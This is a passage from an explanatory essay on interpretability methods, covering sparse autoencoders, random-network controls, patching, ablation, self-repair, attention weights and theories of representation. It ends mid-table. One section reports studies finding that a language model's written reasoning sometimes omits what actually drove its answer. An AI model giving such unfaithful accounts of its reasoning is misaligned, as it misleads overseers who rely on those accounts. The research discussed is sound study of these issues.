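A researcher who trains a probe must already have a property in mind. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers hope to find properties that nobody has labelled. They feed it a large number of recorded activation vectors from one layer. It produces a dictionary of directions, called features, and for each vector a list of which features are active and how strongly. Training reduces the sum of two terms:

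loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₘ|)

Here *x* is the recorded vector, *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the strengths of the *m* features. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the use of features.

For a layer with two neurons, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could rebuild the activation (3, 3) from 3 units each of (1, 0) and (0, 1), for a total strength of 6, or from about 4.2 units of the diagonal direction alone. Both reconstructions are accurate, but training favours the diagonal because its lower total strength incurs a smaller penalty.

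This gives an economical description of the activations, though a different dictionary might do equally well. The loss includes no term for the network's output or for whether a feature means anything to people. Researchers look for meanings afterwards by reading the texts on which a feature is most active. Because there may be tens of thousands of features, they usually have a language model write the labels. They then score each label by whether a language model can use it to tell which words in a text activate the feature.

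In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. As a control, the researchers ran a trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell close to chance.

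The control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still receives the same starting vector each time a given token occurs, and its layers may preserve enough of that vector for the autoencoder to find a direction for the token. One feature in a fully randomised network was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. The language model's label for it was about people or things that have authority over something, which made a simple token detector sound much more interesting than it was.

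Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had labels that fitted well. In the random networks, features remained tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. The autoencoders therefore found something in trained models that they did not find in random ones, but the average score did not show this difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest, and they mention earlier work on board games in which sparse autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

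### The dead salmon

A well-known warning of this kind comes from neuroscience. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods.

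Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels showed a significant difference at the 0.001 level, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About 8 voxels should pass at that level by chance, and false positives can clump because neighbouring readings tend to be similar. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a threshold of 0.25. They were objecting to how often investigators in their own field left out this correction.

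Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did something similar with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave it random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the averages varied correlated with whether the review was favourable. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

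The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading. The salmon's voxels contained only noise, and a statistical correction removed the finding. The random BERT probably carried information about sentiment, because a random network still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors, and averaging the vectors in a sentence preserves some information about its words. In that case the probe's accuracy was real, and the error would be to attribute it to something BERT had learned. Méloux and colleagues agree that the problem in their field is more fundamental than a missing statistical correction.

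Their first remedy is to compare a trained network with random ones. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network therefore meets the usual 0.05 threshold only if it beats all 20. If one random network matches it, *p* rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

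They tried the test on probes for BERT. With 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer passed the test against random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed, and the measured effects became much smaller. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have reported a finding at every layer.

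This test more often removes the evidence for a claim than shows the claim to be false, so BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and a test with only 20 random networks can easily miss a modest difference. Averaging all the activations in a sentence may also have hidden something that a better probe would have found.

The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. In another experiment, to test whether a small Pythia model encodes the locations of places, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. This comparison measures what the layers add to the information already in the word vectors. By the final layers, the trained model did better than the random versions. If they had randomised the word vectors too, the trained model's advantage could have come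 entirely from its word vectors, as much of the information about tense did in the experiments on sentence pairs.

Méloux and colleagues call this kind of test "a very low bar". Passing it shows that training made a difference, but the network may still make no use of the property. They think the underlying problem is that many questions about networks lack *identifiability*, meaning that the available evidence does not single out one answer. They propose that researchers specify which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure an explanation's errors. Researchers can choose these to suit their purposes, but which explanation then has the smallest error depends on the network. Researchers should then report how many other explanations do about as well. This would stop people from presenting one of several equally good answers as the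 only one, though it would not make a hard question answerable. Some methods that intervene on networks also find explanations in random networks, so recording is not the only source of this ambiguity.

### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can treat this text as another kind of record. It is already in ordinary language, so they don't have to train a probe to read it. Reading the text doesn't establish whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Comparing it with a random network's output doesn't help, because that output would be gibberish.

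Méloux and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 to 2025 for the claim that a model's written reasoning is typically unfaithful, meaning that it does not match the computation behind the answer. "Typically" may be too strong. The title of the most recent study, by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues in 2025, says only that such reasoning is "not always faithful", and the title of a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues makes a similarly limited claim. Rohan Ajwani and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can also write confident, plausible justifications for predictions that had entirely different causes. These findings show that nobody should accept the text as an accurate report without checking, but they don't establish how often a particular model's reasoning is unfaithful, or on which kinds of question.

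The plausibility of a model's written reasoning is weak evidence that the model reached its answer that way, because a fluent writer can find a plausible justification for almost any answer. But written reasoning has an advantage over a label that researchers attach to a feature, because it can be among the causes of the answer. The model processes its earlier tokens when it generates later ones, so a model that writes down subtotals while adding a column of figures may well go on to use them.

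A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still omit something else that influenced the answer. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds that the answer is probably B. The model writes a derivation of B that never mentions the remark. Reading the derivation more carefully will not show whether the remark mattered, but a researcher can find out by asking the same question many times with and without the remark. If the model chooses B much more often with the remark, the derivations leave out part of what produced the answer. This experiment changes only the input, so it does not show how the effect arose inside the model.

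### Predicting the effect of a change

Researchers often choose features from a sparse autoencoder by how closely their activity is associated with a behaviour, then weaken or strengthen those features to alter the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such scores do not in general determine what effect weakening or strengthening a feature will have. Recordings show how the output varies, but only along the directions in which the recorded activations vary, so two networks could agree on every recording and still respond differently to a change in some other direction. In their simplest example, as in the two-channel network, a probe reads the activation that has no effect on the output.

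The proof does not show how often this happens in practice, so Guo and colleagues also ran experiments on four language models. They removed individual features and compared the effect with two predictions, one from a probe and one from the gradient of the output. Among removals that had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the model's probability for the answer would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The probe did so in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe could score below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It also read only the last token of the prompt, and many of the features were active only on earlier tokens.

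In one example, a model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first hardly changes this probability, while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. This example was chosen after the overall results were known, so it only illustrates what can go wrong.

Although computing the gradient does not change any activation, it predicts the effects of interventions well because it comes from the equations that connect the activations to the output, whereas a correlation comes only from the values that the activations happened to take. Someone who has a structural causal model can similarly work out the effect of an intervention without performing it. For a large network, the gradient gives this effect only approximately. When Guo and colleagues added a feature's direction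 at five times the feature's largest recorded activity, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half of the predicted size.

They still recommend discovery scores for finding candidate features. A researcher can record activations once and use them to train probes for many properties or rank every feature in a dictionary. Removing features one at a time would take a new run for every feature on every prompt, and some dictionaries contain a million features. A poor ranking wastes some experiments and may miss good candidates, but the experiments will still show which of the chosen features have an effect.

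Recordings can also show that a claim is false. A feature's label, such as "harmful requests", comes only from texts on which the feature *was* active, so it does not establish that the feature is active whenever someone makes a harmful request. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this kind of assumption by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features with high scores for interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures, because people who compared a sample of the texts that did not activate the feature with the originals judged 79 per cent of them indistinguishable, against 83 per cent for real activating texts.

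Most of the features did well, although Tian and colleagues had first excluded many that were rare or stopped responding when they shortened the text. They also found that features from larger dictionaries were less reliable on average. For the features that failed, recording alone is enough to reject the broad reading of the label, because a feature's activity cannot explain how the model handled a text on which the feature was inactive.

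## What can be learned by changing a network's internal states

Guo and colleagues could not tell from recordings which features affected a model's answers, so they removed the features and observed the effects. Researchers can also copy an activation from one run into another, or shift an activation in a chosen direction. These edits look like interventions in Woodward's sense, and they rule out some explanations that are consistent with the recordings. It is less clear what they tell us about an unedited network.

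### Ablation, patching and steering

To ablate an attention head, a researcher runs the network on a prompt and scores its answer, then runs the same prompt again but replaces the head's output with a new value and lets the rest of the computation continue from it. The effect of the ablation is the change in the score. The new value may be zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on an unrelated text (*resample ablation*). Early researchers disabled parts of networks at random and found that performance declined gradually, as Millière and Buckner report, but a researcher has to target a particular head to learn what it does.

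The score is usually based on *logits*, the raw numbers a language model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.

Activation patching takes three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the example of a "clean" prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a "corrupted" one, "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt and records the output. In the last run the researcher gives the model the corrupted prompt again but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters to the answer. The share of the behaviour that the patch restores is

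(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the score is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and that it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The share is

(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A patch that did nothing would give a share of 0. If the patched score were −3, the share would be about −0.17, which would mean that the component works against the right answer.

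Two components that carry the same information might each restore 0.75 when patched alone, and some components do little unless others change too, so 0.75 is not the component's share of the total effect. Zhang and Nanda found that patching several neighbouring layers together usually gave a peak effect at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone.

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction *v* to an activation *h*:

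*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Researchers often choose *v* by subtracting the average activation for one group of texts from the average for another. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, activations average (5, 4) for the singular sentences and (4, 5) for the plural ones, so *v* is (1, −1). Adding *v* once to the plural point (1, 2) gives (2, 1), which is one of the singular points. Adding it five times gives (6, −3), which is far from any activation the researcher recorded.

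### Do these edits meet Woodward's conditions?

Ablation, patching and steering meet the conditions for an intervention about as well as any experiment could if the variable is the activation itself, because the researcher reruns the same input and the software changes only that activation. Ablation and patching also cut the activation off from its usual causes, whereas steering is a "soft" intervention because the steered activation *h*′ still depends on the original activation *h*.

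Researchers who overwrite a network's activations usually want to learn more than the effect of the edit itself, such as what an attention head does when the model runs normally, or whether the model relies on some concept. An edit can be a valid intervention on an activation and still mislead researchers about these questions.

### States the network never reaches on its own

Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that an ablation may produce a combination of activations that no input could produce. The model was not trained on such states, so its behaviour in them may be weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

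Removing an attention head can change a logit by a different amount than the head directly contributes, because of a step that people often treat as a technicality. Just before computing the logits, many transformers divide the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and one head directly contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head takes away this 0.5, leaving 9.5, but it also makes the stream a little smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number. If the remaining contributions become 1.02 times as large, the logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component behaves differently.

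Rushing and Nanda studied one head of a small Pythia model on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most. Resample ablation shrank the divisor on about 91 per cent of these tokens, and setting the head's output to zero shrank it on all of them. Setting another head's output to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid setting outputs to zero or to keep the divisor fixed.

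Zhang and Nanda have a similar worry about a popular way of corrupting prompts, adding a lot of random noise to the vectors of the important words. They tested it on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small, an early language model, tends to complete with "Mary". Certain heads copy the name they attend to, and on ordinary sentences they put an average weight of 0.58 on the right name. Swapping the names only reversed the roles in this pattern, but noise split the heads' attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. When the researchers restored the heads that normally guide this copying, the model's preference for the right name recovered fully after a swap but only about halfway after noise. The noise seems to have disrupted how the heads work as well as removing the information they needed.

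An unnatural edit to a network's internal states has a real effect, but that effect may not show how the network normally works. Similarly, heating a plant to 1,000 degrees kills it, but a gardener learns nothing from this about how the plant responds to water.

### Choosing the corruption and the score

Kevin Meng and colleagues had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, recalls facts mainly in the MLP blocks of its early and middle layers. These blocks are the parts of each layer that process each token's vector separately. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, as in the Colosseum example, the peak hardly stood out. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.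 Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the peak was an illusion, and for some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak.

The measured effect of patching also depends on the score used. In GPT-2 XL, patching the last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times as much effect as patching its middle tokens when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. Probability can also hide the effect of a head that makes the right answer less likely, because it can't fall below zero. In the sentences about John and Mary, the corrupted prompt gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so patching in such a head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Zhang and Nanda found one of these heads using logit difference but not using probability.

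Some of this variation in results is harmless, because different swaps answer different questions. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum helps to answer why the model says "Paris" rather than "Rome". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" missed most of the heads that copy the answer, while changing the two names at the start of the sentence found all of them with almost every technique. Van Fraassen would expect this, since why-questions with different contrast classes can have different answers. A researcher therefore has to say which contrast an experiment used. Adding noise is harder to defend in this way, because it does not specify what the model might have said instead.

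### When later layers make up for a loss

Removing a component may also have little effect because later parts of the network change what they do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer adds directly to the logit of the model's answer. For most prompts and layers, removing the layer lowered the logit by less than this amount, although a drop at least as large would be expected because later layers may also depend on the layer's output.

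In their examples, removing one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer. Some later MLP blocks that had been pushing against the answer also pushed less. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with losses.

Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation for single heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. They measured it by comparing the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They estimate that the shrinking normalisation divisor alone can make up for around 30 per cent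 of a head's direct contribution, but warn that this figure is not precise.

Removing a component can change a network's output by less than the component contributed, even when no other component takes over its work. Suppose that an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but came to think that much of the self-repair might be a side effect of other mechanisms.

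Recent work suggests that opposition between layers is common even when nothing has been removed from the network. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families they examined, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had written. Layers further apart did not show this pattern on average. In a model whose training they could follow, the opposition was absent early on and had begun to appear about a fifth of the way through.

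Because a negative average alone would not prove that one layer responds to another, Patrawala and colleagues altered the strength of a layer's contribution. The next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. They interpret this as layers proposing features and later layers rejecting the unsuitable ones, which goes somewhat beyond the measurements. They also suggest that the finding may help explain why steering often needs very large values of α, since the next layer may cancel part of what the researcher adds.

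Compensation makes it unclear what we should call a component's effect. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct contribution but no effect when removed is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Woodward's distinction between total and direct causes seems to answer this. A researcher can remove the head and let everything else respond, which gives its total effect, or remove it while holding the later components at their original values, which gives its direct effect. These are different quantities, and neither is the "true" effect. People who only want a list of important components may not need to choose between them, because a few components usually matter so much that their effects remain visible after partial compensation, though borderline components could still be misclassified.

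### Redundancy without compensation

Single ablations can mislead even if no other component responds to them. Take the two-channel network again, with *h*₁ = *x* and *h*₂ = *x*, but let the output now be the larger of the two activations:

*y* = max(*h*₁, *h*₂)

For *x* = 1, the possible ablations give these results:

| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(*h*₁ = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
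| do(*h*₂ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing both neurons changes the output from 1 to 0, but removing either one alone leaves it at 1, so a researcher who removed one at a time would conclude that neither matters. When one is removed, the other's activation is the same as in the ordinary run, so nothing has compensated for the loss. Patching in the other direction, by setting either neuron to 1 when *x* is 0, raises the output to 1, which shows that each neuron is enough to produce the output even though neither is necessary for it.

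Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers could switch off many attention heads without much effect, and describe such heads as "redundant or superfluous". A superfluous head does nothing useful, whereas a redundant one does something that another head also does. Researchers cannot tell the two apart by removing heads one at a time. They might by removing pairs, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, and three heads might do the same thing. In practice, researchers need some reason to suspect particular groups of heads of overlapping.

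### Patching through a dormant route

Researchers often suspect that a concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons rather than to a single neuron. They can then patch only the part of an activation that lies along that direction, or within a *subspace* defined by several such directions. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that such a patch can have the expected effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

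A third neuron in the small network is enough to show how this can happen:

*h*₁ = *x*

*h*₂ = *x*

*h*₃ = 0

*y* = 2*h*₁ + 4*h*₃

In ordinary runs, only *h*₁ affects the output. The second neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The third is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

Now suppose that a researcher patches the direction in which *h*₂ and *h*₃ rise together. This means copying the average of the two from one run to another while leaving the difference between them alone. When *x* is 1, *h*₂ is 1 and *h*₃ is 0, so their average is 0.5. When *x* is 0, their average and their difference are both 0. If the researcher copies the average of 0.5 into the run where *x* is 0, both neurons become 0.5, and

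*y* = 2 × 0 + 4 × 0.5 = 2

This is exactly the output for *x* = 1, but *h*₁, which produces the output in every ordinary run, is still 0. The patch activated *h*₃ using the information in *h*₂. Because the output matches, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network stores *x* in this direction and uses it to produce the output.

Patching the neurons separately would expose the mistake here. Copying *h*₂ from the other run has no effect on the output, and copying *h*₃ changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand how to split a direction into its idle and dormant parts. The risk of this mistake is also greater when a researcher uses training to find the direction with the largest effect, because the search selects directions by the size of their effect, regardless of how they produce it.

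Makelov and colleagues reported the effect in real language models as well as in a small mathematical example, but did not think it made subspace patching useless. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations could count as illusions. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

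Neither objection changes the arithmetic of the small example. A patch can produce the right output without using the normal route, so the output alone cannot show that the patch used that route. But Wu and colleagues have a point that it is hard to tell which cases are illusions. A neuron that is dormant on every prompt the researcher tried may be active on others. If *h*₃ carries the output for some other kind of input, the patch has used a real route in an unusual situation, and "illusion" seems too strong a word.

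### The dispute over attention weights

Before patching became common, researchers argued about a simpler way to explain a network's outputs: highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. People used this method because attention weights seem to measure how much each word matters. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) recount the criticism of it in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*.

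Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed in 2019 that scrambling a trained network's attention weights sometimes did not harm its performance. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output unchanged, and argued that the original weights therefore could not explain the output. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that they could sometimes set more than 90 per cent of the weights to zero without affecting performance. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that some of the tasks were too easy to need attention, since networks with equal weights on every word did just as well. They also objected to changing the weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. When they required the alternative weights to come from a network whose parts had trained together, the weights could change much less without changing the output.

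Grimsley and colleagues judge these experiments by Woodward's account. They say that an intervention must be "surgical", and they take this to mean that the experimenter holds all other relevant variables fixed. Attention in these networks comes last, after a long series of calculations on the words, and the experimenters did not control those calculations. They conclude that the experiments are not surgical and that attention weights cannot give a causal explanation. They also argue that the depth of modern language networks prevents causal explanation by manipulating their parts, and they recommend non-causal explanations instead.

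This asks for more than Woodward does, since he holds everything else fixed only when testing for a direct cause, not when finding a total effect. Grimsley and colleagues say that if one variable affects another only through other variables, no surgical intervention can explain the connection. But water affects a plant's height only through its roots and cells, and a gardener can test the effect of watering without holding the cells fixed. Overwriting the attention weights also leaves the earlier calculations unchanged, so it is hard to see what further control the experimenters needed.

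The experiments also do not refute explanation by attention as completely as their critics thought. On Woodward's account, the weights help to explain an output if *some* change to them would change it. Finding another set of weights that gives the same output does not rule out such a change, just as two watering schedules that produce plants of equal height do not show that water is irrelevant. Setting most of the weights to zero gives stronger evidence against attention as an explanation, because it suggests that the highlighted words often made little difference to that output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's networks, which were trained as a whole, seem to address a good but different question, namely which weights training could have produced. Someone who wants to know how a particular trained network reached an answer can reasonably change its attention weights and leave the rest of the network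 alone.

Grimsley and colleagues are more convincing when they say the relevant variables lie outside the attention layer. By the time attention acts on the vector for "not", earlier layers may have mixed in information from the rest of the sentence. A large weight on that vector therefore does not show that the word "not" mattered, and a researcher would have to change the word to find out.

### Grading claims by Pearl's levels

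Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that researchers match each claim about a network to one of Pearl's three levels: association, intervention or counterfactuals. Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

Suppose a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but it does not show that the layer computes refusal. If a researcher then replaces the activations and the model refuses more often, the researcher can say that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues would still object to claiming to have found *the* refusal mechanism, since there may be others, or to assuming that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply when it should refuse).

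At the level of counterfactuals, a researcher takes one successful jailbreak and asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. An answer applies to that run and may not apply to other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how one reads words like "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, and Joshi and colleagues do not present it as a count of false findings. One way to overclaim is to describe a component as necessary because patching it restores an answer. The patch shows only that the component is sufficient under those conditions. Another component might also be sufficient, as in the network with two redundant neurons.

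Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is right about Jones, who recovered after taking the drug, because nobody can rerun the case without it. Pearl's method for such cases is to infer the unobserved facts about Jones, change the treatment in a causal model, and work out the result with those facts held fixed. Joshi and colleagues apply this method to a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have output if layer 5 had taken the value it takes for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that ordinary patching changes the activation but lacks the structural model needed for the other steps.

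But the researcher already has that structural model in the network's computational graph. As McGrath and colleagues explain, the input serves as the outside conditions and determines every activation. Anyone with the weights and the prompt can reproduce the run, so there are no unobserved facts about it to infer. The researcher can rerun the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum value at layer 5 and read the answer. If the software picks tokens at random, the researcher can reuse the same random numbers. A user without access to the model cannot do this, and small differences between computers may occasionally matter, but the counterfactual can still be verified in principle.

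The same is true of necessity, which Joshi and colleagues place at the counterfactual level. A researcher can test whether a component was necessary for one answer, given a particular replacement value, by replacing it and seeing whether the answer changes. If an ablation has no average effect, the results for each prompt also show whether it made no difference on any prompt or helped on some and hurt on others. The drug trial could not show this about its patients.

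Their doubt makes more sense if it concerns *which concept* the researcher changed. Suppose that every harmful request in a researcher's dataset is also rude, and every harmless one is polite. The researcher subtracts the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones, adds the resulting vector to the run in which the jailbreak had succeeded, and the model refuses. The researcher then knows that adding this vector makes the model refuse that prompt, but not whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful, because the vector may have made it represent the request as rude instead.

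Joshi and colleagues make this point with another example, in which sentiment and topic always change together, so no method can separate them from those data. They also list, as an open question, when patching a transformer gives the same answer as a true counterfactual. The ambiguity would remain even if the researcher had added the vector to a thousand prompts and reported the average, because either harmfulness or rudeness could still have caused the refusals. A question about a concept can be hard to settle even with averages, although a question about a specified activation can be easy to settle for a single run. The researcher should therefore collect polite requests for harmful help and rude requests for harmless help, and see which of them the direction picks out.

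## When an internal state represents something

Suppose the researcher has tested polite requests for harmful help and rude requests for harmless help, and found a direction that distinguishes the harmful ones. Activations along this direction carry information about harmfulness, but they may not *represent* a request as harmful. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difference with letters thrown into a pond. The shape of each letter affects the ripples, so a probe trained on pictures of the water could perhaps learn to name the letters. Nobody would conclude that the pond represents the alphabet, because nothing in the pond uses the ripples to deal with letters, and the ripples cannot misrepresent a letter. If a "T" happens to make ripples like those of an "O", a person who reads them as an "O" makes the mistake.

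### Where content comes from

Philosophers call what a state represents its *content*. Content can be false, so it requires more than information as Fred Dretske defined it in 1981. He held, roughly, that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain, which means that no signal can carry false information. Requiring only a strong correlation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a neuron in a frog's visual system fires at both flies and moving pellets. Its firing correlates better with "a fly or a pellet" than with "a fly", so if correlation fixed its content, firing at a pellet would count as correct.

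Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A state can acquire this function through learning, if it comes to control behaviour because it indicates that thing. A state can misrepresent because it can fail to perform its function. For example, a fuel gauge stuck on "full" still has the function of indicating the fuel level, so it is wrong when the tank is empty.

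Ruth Millikan looks instead at the *consumer* of a signal, meaning whatever responds to it. A beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. On her view, the slap means danger because diving helped the beavers' ancestors when there was danger. The slap would still mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms. In the frog's case, the consumer is the system that catches and digests prey. That system benefits only if the thing it catches is food, so the neuron's signal is false when a pellet triggers it.

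In Nicholas Shea's account, a system's states represent the world through correspondences that explain its success at a task that evolution or learning has shaped it to perform. The correspondence may be a correlation or a similarity of structure. For example, if a rat plans routes through a maze using connections between brain cells that respond to neighbouring places, those connections can represent how the places are arranged. The rat has to *exploit* the correspondence, since an unused one explains none of its success. A mismatch between the connections and the maze can explain a wrong turn.

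Training gives a network the kind of history that these accounts require and the pond lacks. But in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) notes that pretraining and later training have different objectives, and that people may want to explain how a model performs a task it was not trained for.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding proposes three conditions that many of these accounts share, without choosing between the accounts. A network component represents a property if its activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

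A researcher can test for *information* with a probe. If singular and plural sentences are equally common, someone who knows nothing else about a sentence has 1 bit of uncertainty about its number. The probe's expected loss is at least as large as the average uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. Therefore

information ≥ initial uncertainty − probe's loss

A probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits.

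To test for *use*, the researcher changes an activation so that it carries less information about the property, and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the property, so Harding suggests training many probes as stand-ins for them. The change should make all of these probes' predictions less certain, but leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise, a researcher who meant to remove grammatical number might have disrupted the network's encoding of sentence structure instead.

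Harding illustrates *misrepresentation* with an imagined case in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher can shift the activation towards "noun" without changing other properties, and see whether BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Harding points out that copying an activation from another sentence would not be quite the same test, because BERT might have misrepresented that sentence too.

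The tests for use and misrepresentation can give wrong results. In the network whose output was the larger of two activations, removing either neuron changed nothing, so Harding's test would count neither as used. The test for misrepresentation seems too broad. Suppose the probes already correctly classify "waltzes" as a noun with 80 per cent confidence. If changing the activation raises this to 99 per cent and improves the output, the original activation meets Harding's definition of misrepresentation, even though it encoded the right answer less clearly than it might have.

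### Removing a property

*Iterative nullspace projection* removes a property by finding the directions that probes use to detect it. In the earlier layer with two neurons, the direction *w* = (1, −1) separated singular points such as (2, 1) from plural ones such as (1, 2). To remove the part of an activation *h* that lies along *w*, we calculate

*h*′ = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

For (2, 1), *w* · *h* is 1 and *w* · *w* is 2, so *h*′ is (2, 1) − 0.5 × (1, −1) = (1.5, 1.5). The plural point (1, 2) also moves to (1.5, 1.5). Each of the other singular points moves to the same position as a plural one, so no probe could now separate singular from plural points.

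Removing one direction from a real layer usually leaves others that still carry the property. The researcher therefore trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes the direction it finds, and repeats this until a linear probe (one that uses only weighted sums) does little better than always guessing the most common label. Harding notes that a more complex probe may still find the property, and that the removed directions may also have carried other properties.

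Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used the method to find out which properties BERT needs to predict words. In one experiment they left the words visible in the input, and BERT's final layer gave the right word about 94 per cent of the time. They then removed one property at a time from that layer. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions instead. All figures below are percentages, except the number of directions.

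| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
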